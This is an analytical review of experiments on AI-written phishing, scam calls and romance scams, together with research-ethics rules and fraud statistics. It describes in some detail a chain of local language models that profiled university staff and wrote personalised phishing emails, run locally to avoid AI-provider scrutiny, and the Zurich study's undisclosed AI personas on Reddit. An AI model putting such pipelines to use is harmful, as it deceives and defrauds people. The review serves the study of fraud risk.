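The warnings evidently helped, although the groups took part one after another and not in random order. Some of the better-warned participants also refused to give the harmless callers public information, so part of the improvement may have come from greater reluctance to share any information rather than from recognizing fraud better.

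No human caller made the same requests, so the experiment cannot show uplift. Figueiredo and colleagues say that a human comparison would have strengthened the study but that they could not spare people for hundreds of calls.

The role-play makes the figures hard to apply to real offices. Participants lose nothing by giving away an invented password, and they have been paid to be helpful secretaries. One participant who gave out the chief executive's direct number in the experiment wrote afterwards that their real employer, an IT company, never does this by phone. The sample was also heavily self-selected, since about 800 of the 1,099 people who began the study on Prolific never finished it. Many of them may just have reserved a place and moved on to other work.

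After learning that ViKing's callers were machines, 82% of the 240 participants said that they had realised this at once or after a few exchanges. Some may have overstated how perceptive they were. But 124 participants disclosed the secret, so if the 197 who reported recognising a machine were right, at least 81 people recognised it and still gave it the secret. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a later study, measured how well 22 people could label clips of scam calls as AI or human, an ability that seems to have given many of ViKing's participants little protection.

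### What the designs share

| Study | Volunteers | Conditions | Outcome | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 people from university circles | Ordinary, expert, AI, AI with human help | Clicked a link | 12%, 54%, 54%, 56% | Small groups and a single expert email |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 older people | AI only | Clicked a link | 11% | No comparison arm |
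| Gressel and colleagues | 22 people from university circles | AI partner, human partner | Installed an app | 46%, 18% | Different apps, and humans who were not scammers |
| Figueiredo and colleagues | 240 paid online participants | AI caller, four levels of warning | Revealed an invented secret | 77% falling to 33% | Role-play without a human caller |

Unlike the Brigham Young pilot, all four experiments recorded people's actions. Volunteers opened links, installed software and read out passwords, mostly without suspecting that anyone was trying to deceive them. The long conversations and phone calls also gave them time to become suspicious and to be talked out of it, which a single email cannot do.

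The samples are a weaker point, because university members, a computer club and people who do online studies for money probably use technology more than the average adult. Gressel and colleagues argue that this makes their result conservative, since less experienced people should be easier to deceive. That may be true of the level of compliance, but the gap between AI and human partners could be larger or smaller in another population.

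None of the volunteers had anything to lose, and this matters more the further a study follows the steps from receiving a message to suffering a loss. Clicking a link seems almost harmless in real life too, so a volunteer's click is a fair imitation of an ordinary one. Installing a free app is a much poorer imitation of handing over one's savings. A friendly chatbot might be excellent at persuading people to install an app and no better than a human at persuading them to hand over their savings, or the reverse.

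A larger sample would narrow the intervals, and a human arm with the same request would make the comparison fairer. Even then, the volunteers would have agreed to hear from researchers, and people who trust the researchers have good reason to be less suspicious.

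## Field experiments on employees

Unlike volunteers, employees who get a simulated phishing email at work usually don't expect to hear from researchers, and the message arrives among their real mail. Large employers can provide thousands of recipients, enough to detect differences of a few percentage points. If researchers choose at random who gets which email, the test is a field experiment.

### Four kinds of email at one university

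Czybik and colleagues ran their experiment at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, as part of the university's existing phishing training for staff. The 7,741 recipients included researchers, administrators, technicians and working students.

The researchers first checked what a criminal could find out about each person from an email address alone. Web searches turned up public information about 4,010 employees and nothing about the other 3,731. For most of the people with public information, a chain of small language models then produced a personalised email:

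1. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, read the first five search results and extracted whatever seemed to concern the right person.
2. DeepSeek-R1, in a version with 14 billion parameters, condensed the extracts into a profile.
3. Phi-4, also with 14 billion, picked the most appealing sender from a list of 12 invented ones, such as conference organisers and training providers.
4. A version of Phi-4 with extra training on invented examples wrote the email.

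The researchers ran all four steps on their own hardware, as a criminal might to keep an AI company from seeing the requests. They read every email before sending it and removed four with unsuitable content.

For comparison, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, using the same invented senders as the models. The researcher had five minutes to read about each recipient and two minutes to write. The two generic emails each went unchanged to more than 2,000 people. The human-written one asked staff to change their password for Nextcloud, the university's file-sharing service. GPT-4o wrote the other, which invited staff to take a two-minute survey about internal communications.

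A week before the first phishing email, all staff received a briefing with training material and instructions to delete suspicious messages without clicking. They knew that a test was coming but had not been told when it would start. The emails went out during working hours over two weeks, and anyone who clicked saw a page explaining the exercise.

The university had exempted the researchers' server from its spam filter, so the click rate among delivered emails measures how people respond to the messages. If the filter had blocked half of the generic emails and none of the personalised ones, the personalised emails would have got more clicks per email sent, even if staff had found both kinds equally convincing. The filter might also have blocked the clumsiest emails of each kind, so that staff saw only the best ones.

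| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper's 10.0% click rate for the AI-personalised emails is a share of emails sent, although its other main click rates are shares of emails delivered. The version that Czybik and colleagues published in the proceedings of the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026 repeats the 10.0%, along with the 24.2% for the researcher's emails and a combined 3.9% for the generic ones.

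### What remains of "almost triple"

According to the abstract, AI-personalised phishing "almost triples the click rate" of generic phishing, and the introduction gives the ratio as 2.74. The counts in the appendix match that ratio only if the personalised emails include those the researcher wrote by hand (354 clicks on 3,276 personalised emails, against 144 on 3,653 generic ones). The ratio for the AI's emails alone is 2.6.

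*AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the researchers work, says in its subtitle that AI-generated phishing emails are three times as effective as generic ones, but gives 2.4 times in the text. The 2.4 could come from comparing the AI-generated emails with only the human-written generic email (10.0% against 4.1%). It could also be a mix-up, since the paper gives the same figure for the researcher's advantage over the AI.

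A larger problem is that the personalised and generic emails went to different groups of employees. Only employees with public information could get a personalised email, whereas 85% of the delivered generic emails went to employees without any. Employees without public information clicked on 3.6% of the generic emails they received, and those with public information clicked on 5.9%. The headline ratio therefore partly reflects a difference between the two groups. Perhaps employees without public information clicked less because some of them rarely read their work email.

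The experiment also includes a fairer comparison. The researchers divided the employees with public information into three groups by profile length, and randomly chose 200 from each group to receive generic emails instead of personalised ones.

| Length of profile | Clicks on AI-personalised emails | Clicks on generic emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
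| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |
| All | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.8 |

Among comparable people, the AI-personalised emails got about 1.8 times as many clicks as the generic ones (95% interval 1.2 to 2.5). The gain is 4.5 percentage points, compared with 6.4 when the generic figure includes everyone. The effect is still substantial and unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.001).

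The ratio depends on which generic email is the baseline. Among people with public information, the password request got 14 clicks from 283 delivered emails (4.9%), for a ratio of 2.1. The AI-written survey invitation got 18 clicks from 264 (6.8%), for a ratio of 1.5, with an interval from 0.96 to 2.4. The abstract describes the effect as consistent regardless of who wrote the generic email, but in the like-for-like comparison, the advantage over the AI-written one could range from nothing to more than double.

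Delivery rates also differed between the types of email. Among employees with public information, 96% of the AI-personalised emails arrived, compared with 94% of the password requests and 88% of the survey invitations. Abandoned addresses cannot easily explain this, because random assignment should have spread them evenly. The difference has little effect on the result. The ratio is 1.8 if we count only delivered emails and 1.9 if we count every email sent.

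The personalised emails also differed from the generic ones in subject and sender. They were typically about a conference, a collaboration or a seminar and came from an outside sender chosen to suit the recipient, while the generic emails were about a password or a survey. The factor of 1.8 therefore combines the effects of personal details, a different subject and a well-chosen sender. The password request also closely resembled emails from the university's earlier phishing tests, so some staff may have recognised it. Thousands of people received the same two generic texts, which made it easier for colleagues to warn each other. Isolating the effect of personal details would have required another group that received the same kinds of invitation from the same senders, but without anything about the recipient.

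Czybik and colleagues regard their click rates as a lower bound because staff had been warned and the models were small. BIFOLD goes further and suggests that the true effect of personalisation is larger than measured. A warning probably lowers click rates, but as in the disclosed tests, it could either raise or lower the ratio of the personalised click rate to the generic one. Phishing training often teaches people to distrust password requests and impersonal wording. If it protected staff better against the generic emails than against the personalised ones, the ratio would be smaller among untrained people.

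### More information, fewer clicks

The AI's emails worked half as well on people with long profiles as on everyone else. This is surprising, because knowing more about someone should make it easier to write them a convincing email.

The result does not seem to be mainly due to people with a large online presence being warier of phishing. People with long profiles clicked on the generic emails about as often as people with short ones, although with about 180 emails delivered to each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

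Czybik and colleagues attribute the lower click rate to the models. They argue that when a model has a lot of material, it paraphrases and drifts away from the facts, which makes the email less personal. As evidence, they measured how much of each profile's vocabulary reappeared in the email. The median was 17% for long profiles and 18% for the others, a very small difference to explain a halving of the click rate. The difference may also be an artefact of length, since a longer profile has more words to leave out even if the email contains just as many personal details.

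Errors are another possible explanation. The researchers noticed that some profiles mixed up people with similar names, and more material gives a model more chances to get something wrong. In the Brigham Young pilot, volunteers rejected messages over a single false detail. The lures may instead be the problem, because academics with long web pages presumably receive many unsolicited conference invitations and have learned to ignore them. Researchers could test the first two explanations by giving the models only a few verified facts about a random subset of the people with long profiles. If those emails got more clicks, the problem would be how the models use information rather than who receives the emails.

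Other evidence on personal detail is mixed. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a thesis from Utrecht University, describes a phishing simulation at a professional services firm. Emails that GPT-4o or its smaller version had tailored to the organisation led more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual. The thesis suggests that too much personal detail may arouse suspicion. (It also found that AI-personalised emails did better than generic ones, but the generic figures came from earlier campaigns, which makes the comparison unreliable.)

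In the disclosed survey in *Engineered Persuasion*, by contrast, each additional level of workplace detail raised the odds that people said they would click by 28%. The most detailed level mentioned a coworker or a shared project. The survey's emails used supplied facts, whereas the models in Braunschweig had to work out from web pages which facts belonged to which person. Details may well help an attacker only when they are accurate, but this comparison can't confirm that because the survey recorded intentions rather than clicks.

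### The same task for a person and a machine

Most of the comparisons in the Braunschweig experiment are about personalisation. The best test of whether AI writes more deceptive emails than people do is the comparison between the personalised emails written by the researcher and those written by AI. Both went to random samples of employees with public information, came from the same set of senders and covered similar subjects. The researcher's emails got clicks from 24.2% of recipients (95% interval 17% to 34%), and the AI's from 10.4%. An attacker who switched from writing each email by hand to using these models would have cut the click rate by more than half.

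One person wrote all the handwritten emails, however, so the experiment cannot show how people in general compare with AI. A fraudster without this researcher's expertise might have done much worse. The models were also far less capable than the best ones available at the time. In a small trial with consenting participants, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models. Czybik and colleagues treat the researcher's 24.2% as an upper bound for what better models could achieve, but there is no obvious reason a model could not outperform one person with seven minutes per email.

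Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, compared AI with a human writer more directly. Lateral phishing comes from a hijacked account inside the organisation, so the sender's address is genuine. The researchers gave GPT-4 and a communications professional the same instructions for three emails: a supervisor's request for information about professional development, an invitation to reserve solar eclipse glasses, and a job offer. They then edited the professional's emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency.

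Each of 9,129 employees of a large public university received one of the six emails, which bypassed the university's filters.

| Lure | Clicks on the professional's email | Clicks on GPT-4's email |
|---|---|---|
| Request from a supervisor | 334 of 1,541 (21.7%) | 318 of 1,490 (21.3%) |
| Eclipse glasses | 106 of 1,591 (6.7%) | 153 of 1,479 (10.3%) |
| Job offer | 68 of 1,520 (4.5%) | 73 of 1,508 (4.8%) |
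| All three | 508 of 4,652 (10.9%) | 544 of 4,477 (12.2%) |

Because the lures match, this study is better evidence about AI authorship than most of the other large studies. The paper does not clearly describe how employees were assigned to groups, stating only that they "are sampled in random order". The six groups vary in size about as much as they would under simple random assignment.

GPT-4's emails got clicks from 1.2 percentage points more recipients than the professional's, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 2.5. The paper marks this difference as statistically significant, but its reported t-value of 1.84 corresponds to a two-sided p of about 0.07. The whole advantage comes from the eclipse emails. On the other two lures combined, the professional got clicks from 13.1% of recipients and GPT-4 from 13.0%.

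The eclipse result is too large to be explained by chance in who received which email. GPT-4's version also led 62 people to enter data on the linked page, compared with 40 for the professional's. But the result compares two particular emails, and either writer might have written a better or worse one on another day. With only three pairs of emails, the study supports little more than the claim that GPT-4 could match this professional on these tasks. The supervisor's request got more than four times as many clicks as the job offer, so the choice of lure mattered far more than who wrote it.

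The matching also limits the comparison to wording, leaving out the broader skill of planning a deception. If the professional had chosen a cleverer sender or a different level of urgency, the researchers would have edited that choice out to fit GPT-4's version. The wording may also have mattered less than usual because the email used a genuine internal address. Of the 463 employees who entered data, 34 answered a questionnaire, and they agreed strongly that the internal address had led them to trust the email (4.77 on a scale from 1 to 5).

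GPT-4 matched a human writer in one experiment, while a chain of small models did much worse than a human writer in the other. The difference in tasks may explain this as much as the difference in models. GPT-4 had to write three short emails from clear instructions, whereas the small models had to find out who someone was, decide what would interest them and then write to them. Czybik and colleagues say the main weakness of their system is the quality of its profiles. It is apparently easier for a language model to write a fluent request from a supervisor than to pick the right facts about a stranger from five web pages.

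### When the lure changes with the author

Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of the earlier experiments that Czybik and colleagues review. For *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, they worked with three companies based mainly in Central Europe: a hospitality business with fewer than 250 employees, a financial firm with about 1,500 and a manufacturer with more than 30,000.

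The researchers' standard email told employees that their account was blocked and that they had to set up an extra login check to reactivate it. The AI email invited employees to a company survey. ChatGPT 3.5 wrote it using topics from the company's recent LinkedIn posts and material from its press releases, and the researchers added pictures, logos and a button. They chose recipients at random, and nobody received both emails.

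| Company | Clicks on the standard email | Clicks on the AI email |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitality | 2 of 21 | 8 of 18 |
| Finance | 12 of 567 (2.1%) | 125 of 589 (21.2%) |
| Manufacturing | 936 of 17,751 (5.3%) | 499 of 17,753 (2.8%) |

The AI email got ten times as many clicks as the standard one at the financial firm, but only about half as many at the manufacturer. Both differences are far too large to be chance, but neither shows that AI writes better or worse phishing than people do, because the emails also differed in subject. The AI email was also different at each company, so the study tested only three AI emails, and a survey topic that interests a bank's staff might bore a factory's.

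Czybik and colleagues summarise this study as showing click rates above 30%, with AI-written emails sometimes beating traditional ones. Those rates come from the two smaller companies and count clicks only among people who *opened* the email. They do not mention that the AI email did worse at the manufacturer, which received 97% of these emails. Combining all three companies would be just as misleading in the other direction, since the AI email would look a third less effective than the standard one, almost entirely because of the manufacturer.

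At the financial firm, 59 people submitted a password after the AI email and 9 after the standard one, so the AI email's advantage falls from ten times to about six when measured by passwords. People have less reason to expect a login page after a survey invitation than after a message about a blocked account, so some of those invited to the survey may have left when they saw one.

Another comparison in the same study is easier to interpret because the lure stayed the same. One version of the standard email differed only in having a QR code instead of a button. Of the people who opened each version, 7.8% followed the QR code and 8.0% the button, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 0.8 percentage points. This is good evidence that the two work about equally well, although most of the QR data came from a campaign the manufacturer had run a few months earlier. Weinz and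 colleagues could have compared authors in the same way by asking ChatGPT to write about the blocked account.

At the hospitality business, the researchers' first test emails landed in Gmail's junk folder or did not arrive at all, so the company had to add the researchers to its list of trusted senders. Google's browser protection then blocked their fake login page until they reported it as harmless. Like the exemption in Braunschweig, these steps let the researchers measure how people responded, but a real attacker without such help would have reached fewer people with the same emails.

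Sniegowski (2025), a master's thesis at Marquette University titled *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Generated Phishing Campaigns*, tested generic phishing emails from specially trained language models. Czybik and colleagues list it as a large real-world experiment with 23,743 participants and human-written emails for comparison. They report that the AI's emails often seemed more credible because they were relevant and polished. They give no click rates and do not say whether assignment was random or the lures were matched, so their summary provides little evidence that AI made the phishing more effective.

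### Comparisons by security companies

IBM's security team ran an early test at a healthcare company in 2023. ChatGPT wrote a phishing email using information from social networks, and 11% of recipients clicked on it, compared with 14% for the human team's email. According to Weinz and colleagues, the test involved 800 employees. If half of them received each email, the 95% interval for the human advantage runs from about −2 to 8 percentage points. Even with 800 people in each group, the interval would just include zero. The test is therefore weak evidence either that people were better at phishing than ChatGPT or that the two were about equally good. Unless both emails told the same story, the test also cannot separate the effect of who wrote the email from the effect of the story it told.

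Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, has compared an AI system with its own red team, the staff who imitate attackers. Hoxhunt reports that the AI was 31% less effective than the humans in 2023 and 24% more effective in March 2025. The AI system plausibly improved over that period, since the underlying models certainly did. But both percentages are relative to the human team's results, so a decline in those results could also have contributed to the change.

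In a hypothetical example, the red team's click rate falls from 5% to 3% as employees learn to recognise its style, while the AI's rises only from 3.45% to 3.72%. The AI goes from 31% less effective than the red team to 24% more effective, although its emails deceive only slightly more people than before. To rule this out and check whether the lures matched, an outsider would need to see both years' click rates, the emails and how Hoxhunt decided who received which. Hoxhunt also has a commercial interest in the result, since employers have more reason to buy training if they believe that AI now outperforms human attackers.

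## Ethical and legal limits on deceiving research subjects

The employees in the field experiments never agreed to take part, which is a large part of why their clicks are informative, since people who know that a phishing test is coming read their mail differently. Czybik and colleagues cite an experiment by Baillon and colleagues in which people clicked on more phishing emails when nobody had warned them. But research on people normally requires consent, and people can't consent to an experiment they don't know about, so every study of deception has to give up some realism, some consent, or some of both.

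### When the rules allow deception

US federal departments share a set of rules, the Common Rule, for the research on people that they conduct or fund. Researchers must normally explain a study's purpose, procedures and risks before anyone takes part. A committee called an institutional review board can waive consent, so that people don't know they are in a study, or alter it, so that they agree to an incomplete or misleading description. The current text, HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the US health department, sets five conditions for either:

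1. The research involves no more than minimal risk, which is roughly the risk people run in daily life.
2. Researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver or alteration.
3. If the study uses identifiable private information, researchers could not practicably do it without identifying people.
4. The waiver or alteration will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the subjects receive further information afterwards.

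A study that sends people a harmless imitation of a phishing email can plausibly meet all five conditions. Most people already receive real phishing, so one more message with a safe link adds little risk, and nobody can write a spear-phishing email without knowing who the target is. It is harder to judge whether the study would be impracticable with consent. Some researchers have got useful results from volunteers who agreed to a misdescribed study, so a board may well ask why others need to go without consent altogether.

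University guidance distinguishes deception from incomplete disclosure. According to BYU's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure*, deception means intentionally giving subjects false or misleading information, such as a false description of the study's purpose. Incomplete disclosure means leaving information out. William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* treats both as changes to informed consent that a board must approve, unless the research is exempt. It also states that researchers cannot use the Common Rule's exemption for research on normal educational practices for a deceptive study, because deception is not a normal educational practice.

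Another exemption covers brief, harmless interventions with adults who have agreed to them. HHS allows deception here only if subjects agree in advance to be kept unaware of the study's purpose or misled about it. The researchers must also have no reason to think subjects will find the experience offensive or embarrassing, but many people are embarrassed to learn they have fallen for a scam.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code has similar requirements. Psychologists may deceive participants only if the study has significant prospective value and no effective nondeceptive alternative is feasible. They may not deceive people about research that is likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception by the end of data collection; waiting until then keeps participants from warning each other. They must also let participants withdraw their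 data.

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, adapts the ethical principles of medical and behavioural research to studies of computer systems. It describes phishing research as a complicated case because it may combine deception with a waiver of consent. Ethics boards often require a debriefing after deception, partly to repair people's trust in researchers. But a researcher might ask to skip it, arguing that learning about the deception would hurt people more than the deception did. The board then has to weigh the possible harm to participants against the value of the knowledge. The argument for skipping the debriefing is uncomfortable because people who aren't told about a study can't complain about it or withdraw their data, and they may be angrier if they find out some other way.

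The two sets of rules also differ on misuse. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the findings as a risk of the research. *The Menlo Report* says researchers should consider whether criminals could use the published results. Because of this concern, researchers in three of the main AI experiments kept the software that wrote their messages private, so others cannot simply rerun the experiments with newer models.

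In the European Union, researchers also need a legal basis for handling personal data. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (Ruohonen, Koskinen and colleagues, 2025) points out that consent is only one such basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A scientific project may also rely on the public interest. Sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or political beliefs, may require separate consent or a special research exemption. An automated spear phishing program that searches the web for facts about someone can easily pick up such details. Deceiving someone may still be unethical even if researchers have a legal basis for processing their data.

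A test on employees may also need approval from their elected representatives. In German public institutions, this approval would come from the personnel council, which looks after working conditions.

### The Indiana experiments

Much of the early debate concerned an experiment at Indiana University in 2005. Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues collected information about students' friendships from social networking sites. They then sent students emails that appeared to come from a friend, with a link to an outside website that asked for their university password. The university's review board had approved the study without requiring the students' prior consent.

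*Social Phishing* (2007) reports that 72% of 487 students entered a valid password, compared with 16% of a group of 94 whose email came from a stranger with a university address. A verified password is stronger evidence than the clicks that most AI experiments have recorded since, and the students had received no warning or cover story that might have put them on guard.

The researchers informed the students afterwards and set up a website for anonymous comments. The campus support centre received 30 complaints, equal to 1.7% of the participants, counting the students whose names had appeared as senders. Some critics wanted the researchers expelled or prosecuted. No commenter admitted falling for the email, so the comments are weak evidence of how the deceived students felt.

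Finn and Jakobsson defended such studies in *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments* (2007). They argued that surveys and laboratory tests cannot replace an experiment that people experience as a real attack, and that researchers can design one without exposing anyone to real danger. They discussed a study of auction site users in which a forged message linked to the genuine login page, so the researchers could tell who had responded without handling any passwords. The researchers did not debrief the participants, for a reason that *The Menlo Report* later discussed.

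Eleven years later, Resnik and Finn were more cautious in *Ethics and Phishing Experiments* (2018). They still considered it ethical to run phishing experiments without full informed consent, provided that researchers minimise the risks, protect privacy, let people opt out before the study begins and debrief them afterwards. An opt-out requires notice, so it has the same drawback as a warning. It also removes people who object, who may be unusually careful, so the click rates would no longer describe the whole workforce.

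### How three AI studies got approval

The experiment at Braunschweig came closest to having no consent. It was part of mandatory phishing training for staff, and the university does not allow opt-outs from its security measures. Neither the university nor the researchers' institute has a review board, and Czybik and colleagues describe this lack as common in Europe. Instead, the data protection officers of both institutions approved the handling of data, the university's administration and security officer reviewed the design, and the personnel council approved the mandatory training.

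The researchers justify the lack of consent by *The Menlo Report*'s principle of beneficence, which means weighing probable benefits against probable harms. They argue that staff would have received generic phishing emails anyway, and that the personalised ones added little risk because a person had checked each of them. This is a good defence of the generic emails, but ordinary training would not have involved searching the web for thousands of employees and compiling profiles of them. *The Menlo Report* also makes voluntary participation a separate principle and leaves exceptions to a review board. However, the employees had elected the personnel council, a choice research subjects don't have with a review board.

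These safeguards affected the results. The administration and the council insisted on the advance briefing, which probably lowered the click rates. The university's privacy requirements were one reason the researchers used small language models on their own computers rather than a commercial service. The researcher who wrote emails by hand was not limited in this way, so data protection may have widened the human lead over AI. The team recorded clicks anonymously so that nobody would suffer for clicking. They therefore could not check whether, say, administrators were easier to fool than professors, or delete one person's result on request.

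Heiding and colleagues misdescribed their study to the volunteers who consented to it. They described the emails as marketing and did not disclose that they would track clicks and forge sender addresses. A review board agreed that the deception was necessary. Afterwards, the volunteers learned the full design and got advice on reducing the personal information about them online.

Nobody complained, and several volunteers thanked the researchers. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the study did no harm. Even if these volunteers had been as likely to complain as the Indiana participants, there would have been about a 17% chance that none of the 101 complained. Also, people who dislike being experimented on presumably hadn't volunteered.

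Asking for consent left the researchers with a small sample and a cover story that may have affected the measurement, but they did not have to warn anyone about phishing.

The romance-scam experiment needed closer supervision because the deception lasted a week. Gressel and colleagues told volunteers that some information could not be disclosed in advance, but did not tell them that one of their two chat partners was a machine. The ethics board approved this "authorized deception" on four grounds: the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging, disclosure would have invalidated the study, no honest alternative was feasible, and volunteers would be debriefed immediately and could have their data deleted.

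Comparing the study with everyday messaging sets a weak safety standard, since romance scammers also find their victims there. The other precautions were stricter. The researchers screened volunteers for severe distress before they joined. Software searched the chats for signs of anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and an assistant read them twice a day. There were no moderate or severe alerts. A moderate alert would have paused both chats and led to a phone call the same day, with an offer to withdraw. A severe alert would have ended the volunteer's participation and led to a referral to campus counselling.

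The monitoring could not detect distress that began after the last chat, when volunteers learned they had been deceived. One said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." The remark may have expressed surprise rather than grief, but the debriefing is probably the most painful moment in this kind of study.

The safeguards probably also made the volunteers less like real victims. Scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that they looked for lonely people eager for connection, and screening for distress may have excluded some of those at greatest risk. The researchers chose the seven-day limit to keep volunteers from becoming too attached to someone deceiving them, but romance scammers rely on that attachment. These limits applied to both the human partner and the machine, so they do not obviously favour either, but the study does not show which would do better after three months.

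Even a quick debriefing can affect a measurement. In Heiding and Lermen's study, which a review board had approved, the page behind the first link told the older volunteers what the emails were. None of them clicked twice, but some might have without that explanation.

### Harm and backlash

Companies that phish their own staff purely for training are not doing research as the Common Rule defines it, so they don't need a review board's approval. Some treat employees more harshly than a board would probably allow. In a CREST survey, 42% of organisations had disciplined staff over security breaches, and 15% had named and shamed people.

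CREST also ran a laboratory experiment that imitated the consequences of clicking on a simulated phishing email. Participants received a brief message, a mandatory course or lost payment as a punishment. All three reduced risky behaviour compared with a control group. But participants considered the course and the punishment relatively unfair, and both seemed to increase anxiety, while the brief message did not. Losing payment in a laboratory is milder than trouble with one's employer, so the experiment may understate the harm of real sanctions. It also suggests that the harm comes largely from what follows the click. The explanatory page at Braunschweig, which carried no penalty, resembles the brief message that did not raise anxiety.

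CREST advises organisations not to run simulations in secret, because staff who discover them feel watched and stop trusting the security team. The advice is reasonable for training, but it conflicts with measuring how people behave when they suspect nothing.

The lure can cause harm too. In December 2020, during the pandemic, the internet company GoDaddy sent its employees an email that promised a $650 holiday bonus. Those who responded learned that they had failed a phishing test, and the company apologised after the story became public. In August 2024, the University of California, Santa Cruz, apologised for a test email that falsely reported a case of Ebola on campus. Both lures were realistic, since criminals often exploit money worries and disease outbreaks. Researchers who avoid such subjects treat people better but can't find out whether AI is especially good at writing cruel lures.

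The most prominent recent scandal involved persuasion rather than phishing. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts posed as people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers used a second model to guess the recipient's age, sex and politics from earlier posts, so that the argument could be tailored to them. The forum's users had not consented, and its rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

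A university ethics committee had called the project exceptionally challenging and given the researchers non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and follow Reddit's rules. When the researchers told the moderators about the experiment, the moderators made it public and filed a complaint. Reddit threatened legal action, and the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher.

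According to a draft of the study, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. The researchers then agreed not to publish, so their methods never received the normal scrutiny. Like the Indiana study, the experiment had a realistic setting and unsuspecting participants. But the forum's members, unlike the employees at Braunschweig, had no representatives who had agreed to the research on their behalf, and the researchers had broken the forum's rules.

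### What remains out of reach

Some outcomes are too dangerous to test under any of these arrangements, so researchers replace them with safer ones.

| Outcome | Usual substitute | What the substitute misses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of real money | Installing a harmless app, or revealing an invented secret | The caution people take with their own savings |
| Theft of a working password | A click, or a form that does not store what people type | Whether the password was genuine |
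| Months of grooming | A week of platonic conversation | Deep attachment, and repeated requests for money |
| Deception of the most vulnerable people | Older volunteers from clubs and communities | People who are isolated, in distress or unable to consent |

Some of these limits are less rigid than they look. The Indiana researchers verified passwords without keeping them. HHS's examples of harmless interventions include an experiment in which people divide a small amount of cash they have received. If volunteers agreed to be misled, a study could similarly give them money and let a simulated scammer try to get it. People are probably less careful with ten dollars from a researcher than with their own pension, but they would at least have something to lose.

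Researchers can ethically test whether AI deceives people, not only whether it gets past filters. With some form of institutional approval, they have run AI experiments on volunteers in their twenties and their eighties, and on tens of thousands of employees. The outcomes that are off limits, such as stealing people's savings, mostly come after the click, so researchers can still measure clicks instead of evasion.

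Tests without human subjects can also raise ethical problems. Gressel and colleagues also tested whether commercial content filters would recognise romance scams, but they could not ethically send real victims' conversations to the companies that run the filters. Instead, they used 250 conversations written by a language model and partly checked by three experts on these scams.

The ethical argument for leaving people out of a test is stronger when the target is a particular person or a public institution. Czybik and colleagues describe a study in which Hazell used a language model to write phishing emails to more than 600 members of the UK Parliament but never sent them. Sending them without permission could have disrupted Parliament's work, and warning the members would have spoiled the test. For most other questions about whether people click, the obstacles are practical. Researchers need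 a willing employer or enough volunteers, and a board or council that will approve the design.

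## Evidence from real crime

Records of real fraud avoid many of the problems of experiments, because the victims had something to lose and had not signed up for research or been briefed about phishing. But these records seldom show whether the criminal used AI, or how many people the criminal approached without success.

### Complaints and losses

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime. According to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the centre received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, up 26% from 2024. That year the FBI also began to count complaints related to AI. It counted 22,364, with losses of $893 million.

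A complaint counts as AI-related if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". That definition would cover a complaint about a fake AI trading program even if a person wrote every message, but would miss one from a victim who never suspected that a machine had written the email. The headline of PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* presents AI as the cause of the scams, although the article itself correctly describes the complaints as containing references to AI.

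| Crime type | All complaints | AI-related | AI share of complaints | AI share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Romance and similar fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% | 4.3% |

(In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money. The shares by type are approximate, because about 40% of the AI-related complaints do not appear under any crime type.)

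The FBI notes that $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment losses had a reported link to AI, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That is plausible, but the AI-linked share would also be low if most investment scams had not used AI.

The closest UK equivalent is the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body. It covers authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer. Losses rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. UK Finance classifies these cases by type of scam, payment method and where the fraud began, but not by whether AI was used.

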